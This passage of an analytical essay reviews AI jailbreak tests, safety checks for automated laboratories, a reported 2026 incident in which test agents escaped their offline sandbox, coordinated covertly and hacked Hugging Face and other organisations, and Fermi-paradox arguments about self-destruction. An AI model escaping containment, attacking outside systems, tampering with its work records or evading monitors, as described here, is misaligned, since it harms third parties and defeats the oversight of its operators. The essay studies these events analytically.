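|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| Biomni | 24% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| STELLA | 2% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 50% | 28% | 4% |

A difference of two percentage points amounts to one request, so many of these changes are too small to mean much. But the DrugAgent harness made GPT-5.2 far more compliant. No harness had this effect on GPT-6-Luna, the newest of the four models.

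GPT-6-Luna did worse against a program that kept rewording each request based on the previous answers. This attack succeeded on 2% of requests when the model was alone and on 8% to 30% when it was in a harness. For GPT-5.5, the success rate rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%.

Even the low rate of harmful answers to direct requests may not be due to restraint. Inside DrugAgent, GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused only about 9% of direct requests, yet only about 1% of its answers were harmful. If the rest were harmless because the system was incompetent, a more capable version could be more dangerous.

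It is unclear what in a harness weakens a model's refusals. Switching off the tools or memory of two harnesses made little difference. Greater scientific ability does not explain the weaker refusals either. STELLA raised GPT-5.2's score on a test of difficult science questions from 62% to 76% without making the model more compliant, while DrugAgent lowered the score to 28%.

The experiment has two important limits. GPT-5.5, one of the four models tested, judged whether the answers were harmful in place of a chemist, and nobody tried the answers in a laboratory. The agents were also obeying a malicious user, so their failures concern harm to others rather than an experimenter's own accidents. Still, as in Payne's nuclear games, the models' restraint depended heavily on the setting.

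### Limits on physical experiments

Some automated systems already run physical experiments. Ding and colleagues mention a mobile robot that searched by itself for materials that use light to drive chemical reactions, and a laboratory that made dozens of inorganic compounds. In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the algorithm uses the result to choose the next one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that errors matter more in this setting than in conversation, because a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard.

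According to *Safe-SDL* (2026), language models lack the awareness of physical limits that human researchers gain through training and experience. Engineers therefore put checks outside the model. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes software that simulates each experiment first and blocks it if it would overfill a container, cause machinery to collide or mix chemicals that react dangerously. Scientists can later review a reconstruction of the run. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes other designs that let the model plan freely but require separate authorisation before any action. It also notes that some so-called laboratory agents do not prepare samples or complete a whole cycle of research by themselves.

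These checks are useful against dangers that somebody has thought of. The controller had already strained the tokamak before the physicists who ran it told the AI researchers not to use certain coils. The designers of Castle Bravo left a lithium reaction out of their calculations, so a checklist they wrote for the bomb would have left it out too.

Simulating an experiment first does not fully solve this problem. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) that simulations are often crude and that agents are particularly good at exploiting a flawed setup. An experiment that looks safe in simulation might therefore be dangerous in the laboratory.

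Tomašev and colleagues also expect physical testing to remain slow and expensive even as AI makes new ideas almost free. Slow, expensive testing would limit the number of trials in models that treat invention as a repeated gamble, because a dangerous chemical cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes it. However, automated laboratories could let people without years of hands-on training make dangerous chemicals or germs. In Sotos's model, that would increase the number of actors able to end civilisation.

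### Attacks on real systems in 2026

Software experiments are cheap and fast by comparison, and in 2026 several AI agents ran them on real systems unrelated to their tasks. The largest known case began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI wanted each agent to work alone and offline, but some agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another, and then a way to get online.

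Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research investigated what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

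The agents were trying to pass their test, though many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Most agents had already cheated to find the answer they had to submit, but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how agents found their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

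The agents used several previously unknown security flaws, so their methods were partly new to the world. They also often recognised that what they were doing was wrong. One agent reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure outside its task and paused, but it continued when another agent posted a go-ahead. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in.

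Other agents refused to take part in the attack, and OpenAI quotes some that called it unethical. It also reports that some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Agents also rejected a proposal to email a dataset's owner and ask for access, because one of them had raised an ethical concern about it. The group's standards were inconsistent, since it was breaking into a company's servers, but it had not abandoned every limit.

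OpenAI had already described similar persistence in July. It wrote that earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, whereas a new model often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside its restricted environment. Such persistence is useful in a researcher working on a hard problem, but dangerous in an agent that has an impossible problem and can get out of its restricted environment.

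There are reasons not to generalise too far from the July attack:

- OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for the public. In a later test, the instructions and software around its public models cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.
- METR's team had only six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of agents' work, most of them far too long to read in full. They left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and could not rule out that it had misled them.
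- The investigators could not run the research model themselves, and whether the attack was part of a broader pattern was outside the scope of their investigation.

Similar incidents have happened elsewhere, however, so the problem is not limited to one company or one model. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. One of the models published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters.

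### Harm to others and to the agents themselves

Most of the known victims were organisations other than OpenAI. The agents obtained limited private data and many login credentials from Hugging Face, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four unnamed services. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents also broke into OpenAI's internal research systems, though OpenAI reports no effect on its products or customers' data.

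The agents also broke a service they depended on. OpenAI's agents used it to install software, and earlier versions of the message board had appeared on it in May and June. By 4 July, the agents had used the service so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI then rebuilt it, which erased their messages. As in the fishing game, where agents emptied their lake, heavy use ruined a shared resource that the agents apparently didn't want to destroy. But the damage to the service was temporary, and agents had set up a new board by 8 July.

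Some agents' runs ended because of experiments. An agent might try to shut down the program it was supposed to attack, to see whether an easier version would replace it. If this failed, the agent would almost certainly fail its task, but the others would learn something. Agents acting as recruiters looked for peers with little working time left and urged them to volunteer. METR found several cases in which agents crashed or ended their own runs in such experiments while giving the group useful information. Other agents seem to have crashed by accident while testing ways to tamper with the records of their work.

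Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents described this as "sacrifice" for the collective. The word makes it sound more drastic than it was. Many volunteers expected to fail anyway, because they had cheated to see the answer to their task and thought the scoring program would disqualify them. The model they ran on also kept running in hundreds of other agents, so losing one copy did not endanger the rest.

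After the attack, OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and closed it to its own researchers. This was the closest the July agents came to self-destruction, because their own actions led to the end of their model's use. But people made that decision and could reverse it. None of the agents' inventions destroyed the agents as a group or anything they could not replace. The incidents are good evidence of unforeseen harm to others, but they are not enough to show a tendency to self-destruction.

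### Building successors

AI systems now also help to develop more capable AI systems. This work is unusual because its results can change or replace the system doing it. For example, an AI that discovers a better training method may be helping to create its successor.

OpenAI's research model is a small-scale example of how this can go wrong. In one of the reinforcement learning runs that contributed to it, OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour, so the agents' exploration of loopholes helped shape the model that later agents ran on, and may have made it more inclined to use similar methods in July.

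In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Here, "leads" means that Claude does the work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure depends partly on Claude's assessment of its own work.

This is a steep rise, but Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of its research. Simple arithmetic suggests why. If the 26% is a share of working time and Claude does all of it instantly, the other 74% still takes as long as before, so the whole project goes only about 35% faster. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half of the work instantly. This calculation leaves out any time Claude saves on work that people lead, and the time people spend checking Claude's work.

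AI systems are doing a growing part of the work on their successors, and so far the people in charge have not lost control of it. The figures do not show whether the successors will share the goals of the systems that helped build them. Salib thinks the risk that they will not would make a capable AI hold back from building successors.

### Who held back

People exercised the restraint that mattered most in 2026. After the July attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters for some kinds of work, including work in which the models could execute code. It also paused some training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer. Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity evaluations.

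In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October after tightening security and barring internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents had helped test the new defences by trying to escape. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

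These decisions count against the idea that inventors never hold back when they see a danger. They were also harder than the decision not to create mirror life, which nobody could yet create. The AI companies stopped work already under way in a competitive industry, and OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays" to its research. However, the pauses were short and came after the damage. An internal team at OpenAI had noticed the message-board activity and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was.

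Machines also provided some restraint. A few agents refused to join the attack but could not stop it. An automated monitoring alert on 19 July led people at OpenAI to find out what had happened. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alerts are false. It wants software to eventually shut down dangerous activity without waiting for a person.

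That would be faster, but only as reliable as the monitoring. The Straits Times reports that in a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

Human intervention also makes it harder to learn whether such agents would destroy themselves. OpenAI stopped the July agents just after they had gained full control of one of its research clusters. They had already overloaded the service that carried their messages, and they might have wrecked the machines they ran on or learned to maintain them. Finding out would have required letting the agents continue, at great risk to everyone else.

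## What the silence of the sky says about self-destruction

Nobody can watch an inventive society for a million years to see whether it destroys itself. But such societies may have arisen and died out around other stars, and astronomers have found no sign of any. This silence is the only evidence from beyond the Earth about whether nearly all capable agents destroy themselves, and it is ambiguous, because a galaxy full of dead civilisations could look much like one in which none ever arose.

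### The Drake equation

The Drake equation estimates N, the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we could detect today:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, and L is the average number of years a civilisation stays detectable. The table explains the factors in between. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, points out that the first six factors together give the birth rate of detectable civilisations. N is therefore the birth rate times L, as long as the birth rate is steady. Similarly, if ten guests arrive at a hotel every day and each stays three nights, the hotel has about 30 guests at any time.

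The optimistic case below is Crawford's, and the pessimistic one uses lower values to illustrate the difference.

| Factor | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Stars formed per year (R) | 1 | 1 |
| Share of stars with planets (fp) | 1 | 1 |
| Habitable planets per star with planets (ne) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Share of those planets that develop life (fl) | 1 | 0.001 |
| Share of living planets that develop intelligence (fi) | 1 | 0.001 |
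| Share of intelligent species that become detectable (fc) | 1 | 0.1 |
| **Births per year** | 1 | 1 in 100 million |
| Lifetime in years (L) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Civilisations now (N)** | 1,000 | 0.00001 |
| **Civilisations in 10 billion years** | 10 billion | 100 |

In the pessimistic case, civilisations would have to last 100 million years on average for us to expect even one in the galaxy at a time. In the optimistic case there are 1,000 today, or one for every 100 million stars. The nearest would probably be several thousand light-years away, and Crawford thinks our searches could easily have missed it. A short lifetime can therefore explain why we hear no radio signals, even if civilisations arise very often.

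It is harder to explain why nobody has come here. In the optimistic case, about one star in ten has had a civilisation at some time, yet no civilisation seems to have settled the Earth during the billions of years when it had life but no one to defend it.

### The Great Filter

Hanson's Great Filter argument starts from this absence of visitors. He argues that life on Earth has spread into every place it could use, and that a few individuals can start such an expansion even if the rest prefer to stay home. Slow ships or small self-copying machines could probably reach other stars, and their descendants could fill the galaxy in a short time compared with its age. They would rebuild what they found, for example by surrounding stars with solar collectors, and we would notice. But the planets, stars and galaxies we see all look natural.

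Hanson lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads across the universe:

1. the right kind of star system
2. a molecule that can reproduce
3. simple single cells
4. complex single cells
5. sexual reproduction
6. organisms with many cells
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. humanity's present stage
9. expansion through space

Apparently none of the billion trillion (10²¹) stars whose past we can see has produced a civilisation that got through all nine steps, so at least one must be much harder than it looks.

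It matters which step is the hard one, because the easier the steps behind us were, the lower our chance of getting through the rest. Suppose a star's chance of getting through the whole series is 1 in 10²². If the chance of getting through the steps behind us was 1 in 10²⁰, humanity has a 1 in 100 chance of getting through the rest. If it was 1 in 10¹⁰, humanity's chance is one in a trillion.

This is why Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, hoped that the search for extraterrestrial life would find nothing. Reason's *No ETs Is Good News for Humanity's Future?* summarizes his argument that if life had begun independently on Mars, it would probably have begun millions of times across the galaxy. The origin of life could then hardly be the hard step, so a later step would have to be. But Hanson notes that we would learn little from life on Mars if it shared an origin with life on Earth, which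 is possible because rocks can carry microbes between planets.

A hard step ahead of us does not have to be fatal. If travel between stars is practically impossible, humanity could survive for a very long time without leaving the solar system.

### How reliable self-destruction would have to be

Suppose a million civilisations arose in our galaxy and each independently had the same chance q of surviving and spreading. The chance that none of them spread is (1 − q)^1,000,000. For this to be 50%, q must be about one in 1.4 million, which means each civilisation has about a 99.99993% chance of failing.

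| Civilisations that ever arose | Chance of failure each needs for silence to be 50% likely |
|---|---|
| 10 | 93.3% |
| 100 | 99.3% |
| 1 million | 99.99993% |
| 10 billion | all but 1 in 14 billion |

A failure rate of 99% among a million civilisations would still leave 10,000 survivors, too many to explain the silence of the sky. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) makes the same point against theories in which civilisations nearly always destroy themselves. If only a hundred civilisations ever arose, a failure rate of 99.3% would be enough, but then the rarity of civilisations would explain most of the silence.

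Scattered accidents are very unlikely to be reliable enough to explain the silence. One civilisation might die in a nuclear war and another from an engineered virus, but a third might avoid both because it has a single government and good vaccines. Very few such exceptions are enough to end the silence. Suppose that 999,000 of the million civilisations are certain to fail, and the other 1,000 each have a 1% chance of spreading. On average, about ten would spread, and the chance that none would is about 1 in 23,000.

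A shared cause could explain the silence much better. Suppose there is a 10% probability that the laws of physics allow some experiment that every civilisation tries before it can reach another star, and that always destroys the planet. The chance of silence is then at least 10%, whether there were a thousand civilisations or ten billion, because the same experiment would destroy them all. If the causes were independent accidents, the chance of silence would shrink towards zero as the number of civilisations grew.

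But such a cause has to meet strict conditions:

- Every civilisation must encounter it, whatever its biology and politics.
- It must strike before the civilisation has settlements that could survive the loss of its home planet.
- No civilisation must see the danger in time and avoid it.
- Nothing must survive that could spread later, including machines.

The unforeseen accident in Bostrom's urn fits these conditions best, because physics is the same everywhere. Nobody knows of an experiment that would cause such an accident, and evidence from cosmic rays counts against the collider disasters that physicists have considered. War fits less well, because rivals would have to fail to restrain themselves every time. The astronomer Michael Garrett has suggested artificial intelligence as the shared cause.

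*The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) proposes a slower form of self-destruction, without violence or accident. Intelligent species might choose to have fewer and fewer children until they died out. However, Hanson's argument about expansion is also an objection to this proposal. If even a small group kept having large families and passed on the habit, its descendants would eventually make up most of the population. To explain the silence, depopulation would have to affect every such group on every inhabited planet.

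To explain the silence, the catastrophe must also be permanent. Centauri Dreams' *The 'Great Filter' Tackles Fermi* (2008) reports Bostrom's point that the fall of Rome does not count as a filter, because Europe recovered within about a thousand years. Even extinction might not be enough. Crawford suggests that a planet like Earth could produce a technological species many times, perhaps dozens, over a billion years or more. If so, each planet may have several chances to produce a civilization we could detect.

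Hanson considers it possible, though unlikely, that only one in a million worlds at our stage avoids nuclear war or ecological disaster. Even a survival rate that low would leave most of the Great Filter unexplained, because the universe has so many stars.

### Shared causes that kill nobody

A shared cause does not have to be destructive. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, suggests that technology has a ceiling not far above our own level. If physics doesn't allow anything much better than we can already imagine, no civilisation can build the enormous structures that astronomers look for. The galaxy might then contain roughly 100,000 civilisations, although Corbet calls this figure somewhat arbitrary.

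Every civilisation would face the ceiling, because the same physics applies to them all. But it would not by itself stop them from sending out slow, self-copying probes. Corbet thinks they might lose interest after meeting a few others with similar technology, and might fear that their probes would turn against them. He admits this is probably the weakest part of his argument, since it again requires everyone to make the same choice.

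The "zoo hypothesis", that other civilisations are deliberately hiding from us, has a similar weakness. Crawford considers it the most plausible explanation for the silence if there are many civilisations, but he sees no reason why they should all obey the same rule. He therefore thinks it more likely that civilisations have always been rare.

Even if we knew that a shared cause had kept a million civilisations from spreading, we could not conclude that they had destroyed themselves. They might all have reached the same limit on their technology and still exist.

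### Limits on how long civilisations last

If we assume that civilisations are common, we can use the silence to estimate the longest they could typically last. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, assume that our galaxy has a million Earth-like habitable planets. Each can support life for about 5 billion years and produces a technological civilisation exactly once in that time. The expected number of civilisations at any moment is then

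N = 1,000,000 × L / 5,000,000,000 = L / 5,000

If N is at most 1, so that we are typically the only civilisation in the galaxy, L is at most 5,000 years.

This upper bound holds only under these assumptions, and Rahvar and Rouhani stress that it does not predict how long civilisations last. It also depends heavily on the inputs. They consider anything from 100,000 to 10 million habitable planets plausible, which would put the limit from 50,000 years down to 500. If only 1% of a million planets produced a civilisation, the limit would be 500,000 years. If one in a million did, civilisations could last as long as their planets.

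The weakest assumption is that every habitable planet produces a civilisation. Rahvar and Rouhani defend it by arguing that life began soon after the Earth cooled and that evolution tends towards greater complexity. But we could have evolved only on a planet where life began early enough to leave time for us, so its early start here is weak evidence that it starts easily elsewhere.

The limit is not sharp either. With an average lifetime of 15,000 years, we would expect three civilisations to exist at any given time, but there would still be a 5% chance of none. Even if a few others existed, we might not notice them. Rahvar and Rouhani calculate that if two civilisations existed at once, a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would typically need about 200,000 years to travel between them. They conclude that lifetimes between 5,000 and about 100,000 years are also fully consistent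 with the silence.

Sotos's median lifetime of 700 years for civilisations with advanced biotechnology would fit easily within these limits, but so would a short lifetime from any other cause. Rahvar and Rouhani also count a civilisation as having ended if it only loses its technology.

### Civilisations that go silent and return

The Drake equation assumes that a civilisation is detectable for one unbroken period. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* drops this assumption and models collapse and recovery. It simulates ten possible futures for the Earth over 1,000 years, with 200 runs of each.

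In each simulated year, an active civilisation uses some of its resources. It collapses if the resources run out or, in some scenarios, if a random disaster strikes. After a delay, it starts again with part of its original stock. Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run. An authoritarian society with scarce resources collapsed almost ten times on average, while two societies with abundant resources never did.

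The share of time a civilisation is active, its "duty cycle", ranged from 38% to 100%. The model multiplies this share by total lifespan to get an effective lifetime that can replace L. A civilisation that lasts 1,000 years with a duty cycle of 38% is therefore detectable for only 380 of them, unless it leaves traces that last through its dormant periods. If two such civilisations switch on and off independently, both are active only about 14% of the time.

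The paper suggests that such interruptions, rather than the rarity of intelligent life, may explain the silence. But by this arithmetic the effect is far too small, since a duty cycle of 38% only reduces Crawford's 1,000 civilisations to 380, or a million to 380,000. A civilisation that keeps recovering also gets several chances to reach other stars and needs to succeed only once. The values for collapse and recovery are assumptions about human societies, and the model leaves out interstellar settlement.

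### Dissolving the paradox

The most important reply to these arguments is that we never had good reason to expect other civilizations. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that the Fermi paradox results from using a single best guess for each factor in the Drake equation, as if we knew its value.

They illustrate this with a toy example. Suppose a star's chance of producing a civilisation is the product of nine factors, and we know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2. If we use the middle value of 0.1 for each, the chance is one in a billion. We would then expect 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars, and the chance of an empty galaxy would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from the whole range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

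The difference arises because a few low factors are enough to make the product tiny. The average number of civilisations can be large even when there is a good chance of none. For example, if the galaxy has a 50% chance of containing a million civilisations and a 50% chance of containing none, the average is 500,000, but an empty galaxy would not be surprising.

Sandberg and colleagues then did the same with the real equation. They gave L a range from 100 years to 10 billion, with each power of ten equally likely. They gave by far the widest range to the origin of life, because nobody knows how likely dead chemicals are to form something that can reproduce and evolve. Their estimate of how often this happens per habitable planet centred on once, which is generous, but had a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten.

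Sandberg and colleagues estimated a mean of 27 million civilisations in the galaxy, but a median of 0.32. They put the probability that we are alone at 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. They then considered how different kinds of evidence would change these figures.

| Evidence | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe | Median L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% | 1 million years |
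| No civilisation among 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% | 860,000 years |
| No civilisation within about 60 light-years | 57% | 42% | 450,000 years |
| No civilisation using most of a galaxy's starlight | 66% | 54% | 900,000 years |
| No civilisation has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | 1 million years |

The last column matters most for self-destruction. However strong the evidence of absence, the estimated lifetime of civilisations falls by little more than half, and in the last row it hardly changes. The estimated chance that life begins on a habitable planet falls instead, in the last row from a median of 0.64 to 3 in 10³⁸. We can infer from the silence that at least one factor is small, most likely the one we were least sure about. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that humanity will soon go extinct.

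"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a range of 50 powers of ten for the origin of life, but this range is a judgement and may be too wide. As a check, the paper also combines published estimates of each factor at random, which gives a 30% probability that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% probability that we are alone in the observable universe. These probabilities are lower than those based on the wider range, but still high enough that the silence should not be a great surprise.

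Their conclusion about extinction is less secure than their conclusion about being alone. It would change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the earlier factors to less than about seven orders of magnitude. Finding life on Mars that originated independently might do this for one factor, so by their reasoning too it would be bad news. Without such a discovery, the silence gives us little reason to expect self-destruction.

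### Whether the hard steps came early

Hanson tests his view, that the hard steps came early, against the fossil record. If you had one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and they took 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, you would almost certainly fail. In the rare cases where you succeeded, the last two locks would take about 0.24 hours each, although one is ten times harder than the other, and you would have about 0.24 hours left at the end.

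If intelligent life required several very hard steps, then on planets where it arose, those steps should have occurred at roughly equal intervals, however hard each one was. Hanson finds about five roughly equal periods between major changes in the fossil record. After looking more closely at what happened in each period, he estimates seven to nine hard steps, about 300 million years apart.

The pattern fits his view but does not prove it. The pattern depends on which changes count as major, and some of them may have been possible only after the environment changed, for example after oxygen slowly built up. Hanson's spacing also implies that the Earth will probably stay habitable for only about another 300 million years. Rahvar and Rouhani use up to 1.3 billion years, which would fit three or four hard steps better than seven to nine.

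*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) considers the genetic code and symbolic language as candidates for the hard steps. Sandberg and colleagues also think the change to a genetic system like ours may have been very unlikely, because life based on a simpler system might never have become complex.

Humanity may still destroy itself even if the early steps were hard. Hanson adds two steps to his nine biological ones: a suitable star system and avoiding self-destruction. If the chance of passing each of the eleven is 1 in 100 on average, the chance of passing them all is 1 in 10²², which is enough to explain the silence. Humanity has passed ten of these steps, but its chance of destroying itself could still be 99%, and the sky would be just as silent if that chance were 1%.

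The online essay *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead* draws a much gloomier conclusion from the fact that we exist. Suppose there are two possible universes, each with a million living planets. In the first, only one planet ever produces a civilisation like ours. In the second, all of them do, and all of those civilisations then destroy themselves. Both universes are silent, but the second contains a million times as many civilisations like ours. If we should favour theories in which more observers like us exist, we should be almost certain that we live in the second.

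This rule is the self-indication assumption, the "SIA" of the title. Critics object that it lets us become almost certain of a theory merely because the theory predicts very many observers. If we instead ask only whether a universe contains at least one civilisation like ours and is otherwise silent, both universes meet the condition, so our observations favour neither. As with the anthropic shadow, the disagreement is about what we can infer from our own existence.

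### Traces of dead civilisations

Astronomers could learn more by finding a civilisation that had destroyed itself. Stevens and colleagues worked out what traces different disasters would leave and how long a distant observer might see them.

| Cause | Possible trace | Visible for |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | flash of gamma rays, glowing air, damaged ozone layer, dust | up to 5 years |
| Engineered disease | gases from decaying bodies | 1 to 30 years |
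| Runaway self-copying machines | dusty air and artificial sand | over 1,000 years |
| Pollution of the air | industrial gases | 10 to 100,000 years |
| Pollution of the planet's orbit | a ring of debris | up to 100,000 years |

A nuclear war would be hard to see directly. If all the world's warheads exploded at once, an observer would have to be within about eight times the Earth's distance from the Sun for the flash to look as bright as a fairly close gamma-ray burst. For us to see such a flash from a planet around another star, the explosion would have to be at least a billion times more powerful. The fallout might be easier to detect, because it would make the upper atmosphere glow green for several years, but dust from the war could hide some of the other signs.

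A disease that killed only humans would change the gases in the air for about a year. If it killed all animals, their bodies would release gases for about 30 years, including ethane, which a telescope might detect.

Runaway machines would leave the longest trace of the three. Stevens and colleagues imagine the machines turning a quarter of all living matter into grains about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Like the surface of the Moon, this artificial sand would look much brighter when the light came from directly behind the observer. Rivers might take several thousand years to wash it into the sea.

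Few of these traces would be conclusive. An asteroid impact can also fill the air with dust, so astronomers would need to see several signs of nuclear war in quick succession. Industrial gases could come from a living civilisation. If only the long-lasting gases remained, the civilisation might have died, or it might have stopped polluting.

The odds of finding such a trace are also poor. The number of ruins visible at any time is the number of civilisations that die each year times the number of years a trace lasts. In Crawford's optimistic case, one civilisation dies each year somewhere among about 100 billion stars, so a trace that lasted 1,000 years would be visible at about 1,000 of them. Stevens and colleagues expected the James Webb Space Telescope to study the atmospheres of Earth-like planets only out to about 33 light-years, where there are a few hundred stars. If there are 300,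 the chance that any of them has such a trace is about 3 in a million. If the trace lasted 100,000 years, the chance would be about 3 in 10,000.

Failing to find ruins would therefore tell us almost nothing, but a single clear case would show that another technological species had arisen and destroyed itself. Hanson (2021) argues in *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news* that we should fear such a discovery, because finding anything short of an enormous civilisation would suggest that more of the filter still lies ahead.

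Crawford also recommends looking for traces that build up over time. A civilisation that mined asteroids or built large structures in space would produce a lot of debris, and starlight would push the smallest specks out into the galaxy. Some might have settled on the Moon over the last few billion years. If we found many grains of artificial alloys in lunar soil, we would know that technological civilisations had once been common, though not whether they had destroyed themselves.

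## Whether artificial intelligence could explain the silence

If self-destruction explains the silence, nearly every civilisation must fall to the same cause before it can spread. Artificial intelligence is a natural candidate, because any species that builds computers might go on to build AI, whatever its biology or politics. But unlike a bomb, an AI could travel to other stars itself, so the destruction of its makers might not explain the silence.

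### Garrett's race between AI and settlement

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, argues that civilisations develop AI before they settle a second planet, and that this destroys them. His argument has four steps:

1. Other technological civilisations arise in our galaxy. Early in their history, all of them develop AI and then superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than its makers.
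2. Both stages are dangerous. Rival groups may let AI control their weapons, and its speed could turn a small conflict into a nuclear war. Later, a superintelligence might see its makers as a waste of energy and space, and release a virus to get rid of them.
3. A civilisation with settlements on several planets could survive a disaster on one of them. But superintelligence may be only decades away, while a self-sustaining settlement may take many decades or even centuries.
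4. Almost all civilisations therefore collapse before they settle other planets, and are detectable for only 100 to 200 years.

Garrett then uses the Drake equation to estimate how many civilisations we should expect. He puts the product of its first three factors at 0.1 and, optimistically, the product of the next three at 0.1 as well. With these values, one civilisation appears every century, and if each lasts 100 to 200 years, the galaxy contains one or two at a time. This would fit with our searches having found none.

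Garrett derives only the result of this multiplication. He assumes that civilisations are common, that they all build AI, and that AI destroys them before they settle other planets. The short lifetime follows from these assumptions, not from evidence about how long civilisations last.

Radio silence also doesn't require such a short lifetime. If civilisations lasted 10,000 years, Garrett's formula would give 100 civilisations in the galaxy, and Crawford thinks our searches could easily have missed 1,000. Many biologists would also choose far lower values for the middle factors, as Garrett acknowledges. If their product were one in a million instead of one in ten, we would expect only 0.1 civilisations even if each lasted a million years.

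The absence of visitors is harder to explain, because it is not enough for almost all civilisations to fail before they settle a second planet. At one new civilisation per century, 100 million would arise in 10 billion years. Even if only one in 10,000 of them settled a second planet in time, 10,000 would have had the chance to spread.

A civilisation might still settle another planet in time. A species whose planet had low gravity and a habitable neighbour might settle that neighbour before inventing the computer. AI might also speed up settlement, and Garrett expects it to be a key tool for reaching other planets.

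### Bailey's argument by elimination

A year earlier, Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, had reached a similar conclusion in a different way. He does not estimate how long civilisations last. Instead, he goes through other possible filters and finds reasons to doubt each one:

- Natural disasters seem too rare, since one study put humanity's yearly risk of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 14,000, and probably below 1 in 87,000.
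- If life hardly ever began, the Earth would be an exceptional planet, and Bailey thinks we should assume that it is an average one.
- Climate change is slow enough for an intelligent species to respond.
- Humanity has survived nuclear weapons so far, and they are hard to make.

This leaves newer technologies that are harder to control, and Bailey considers AI a good candidate. He compares it to a second intelligent species on the same planet. The last time two intelligent species shared the planet, modern humans met the Neanderthals, who disappeared.

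This argument depends on ruling out other explanations, and some of them are ruled out on weak grounds. Earth could be extremely unusual among planets and still be typical of planets where somebody wonders about the silence. One species' survival of nuclear weapons for 81 years is also weak evidence of how a million other species would fare.

If AI replaced its makers as modern humans replaced Neanderthals, it might even make the sky less silent, because modern humans went on to settle every continent. Bailey recognises that AI might spread in a similar way, and suggests that the Great Filter could be an AI that outlived its makers and now moves through space, destroying any biological rivals that reveal themselves.

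### Why an AI should be visible

Garrett also thinks machines would be especially well suited to space travel. This leads to the standard objection to explaining the silence by AI, which the online essay *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* sets out. "UFAI" stands for unfriendly AI, an older name for misaligned AI.

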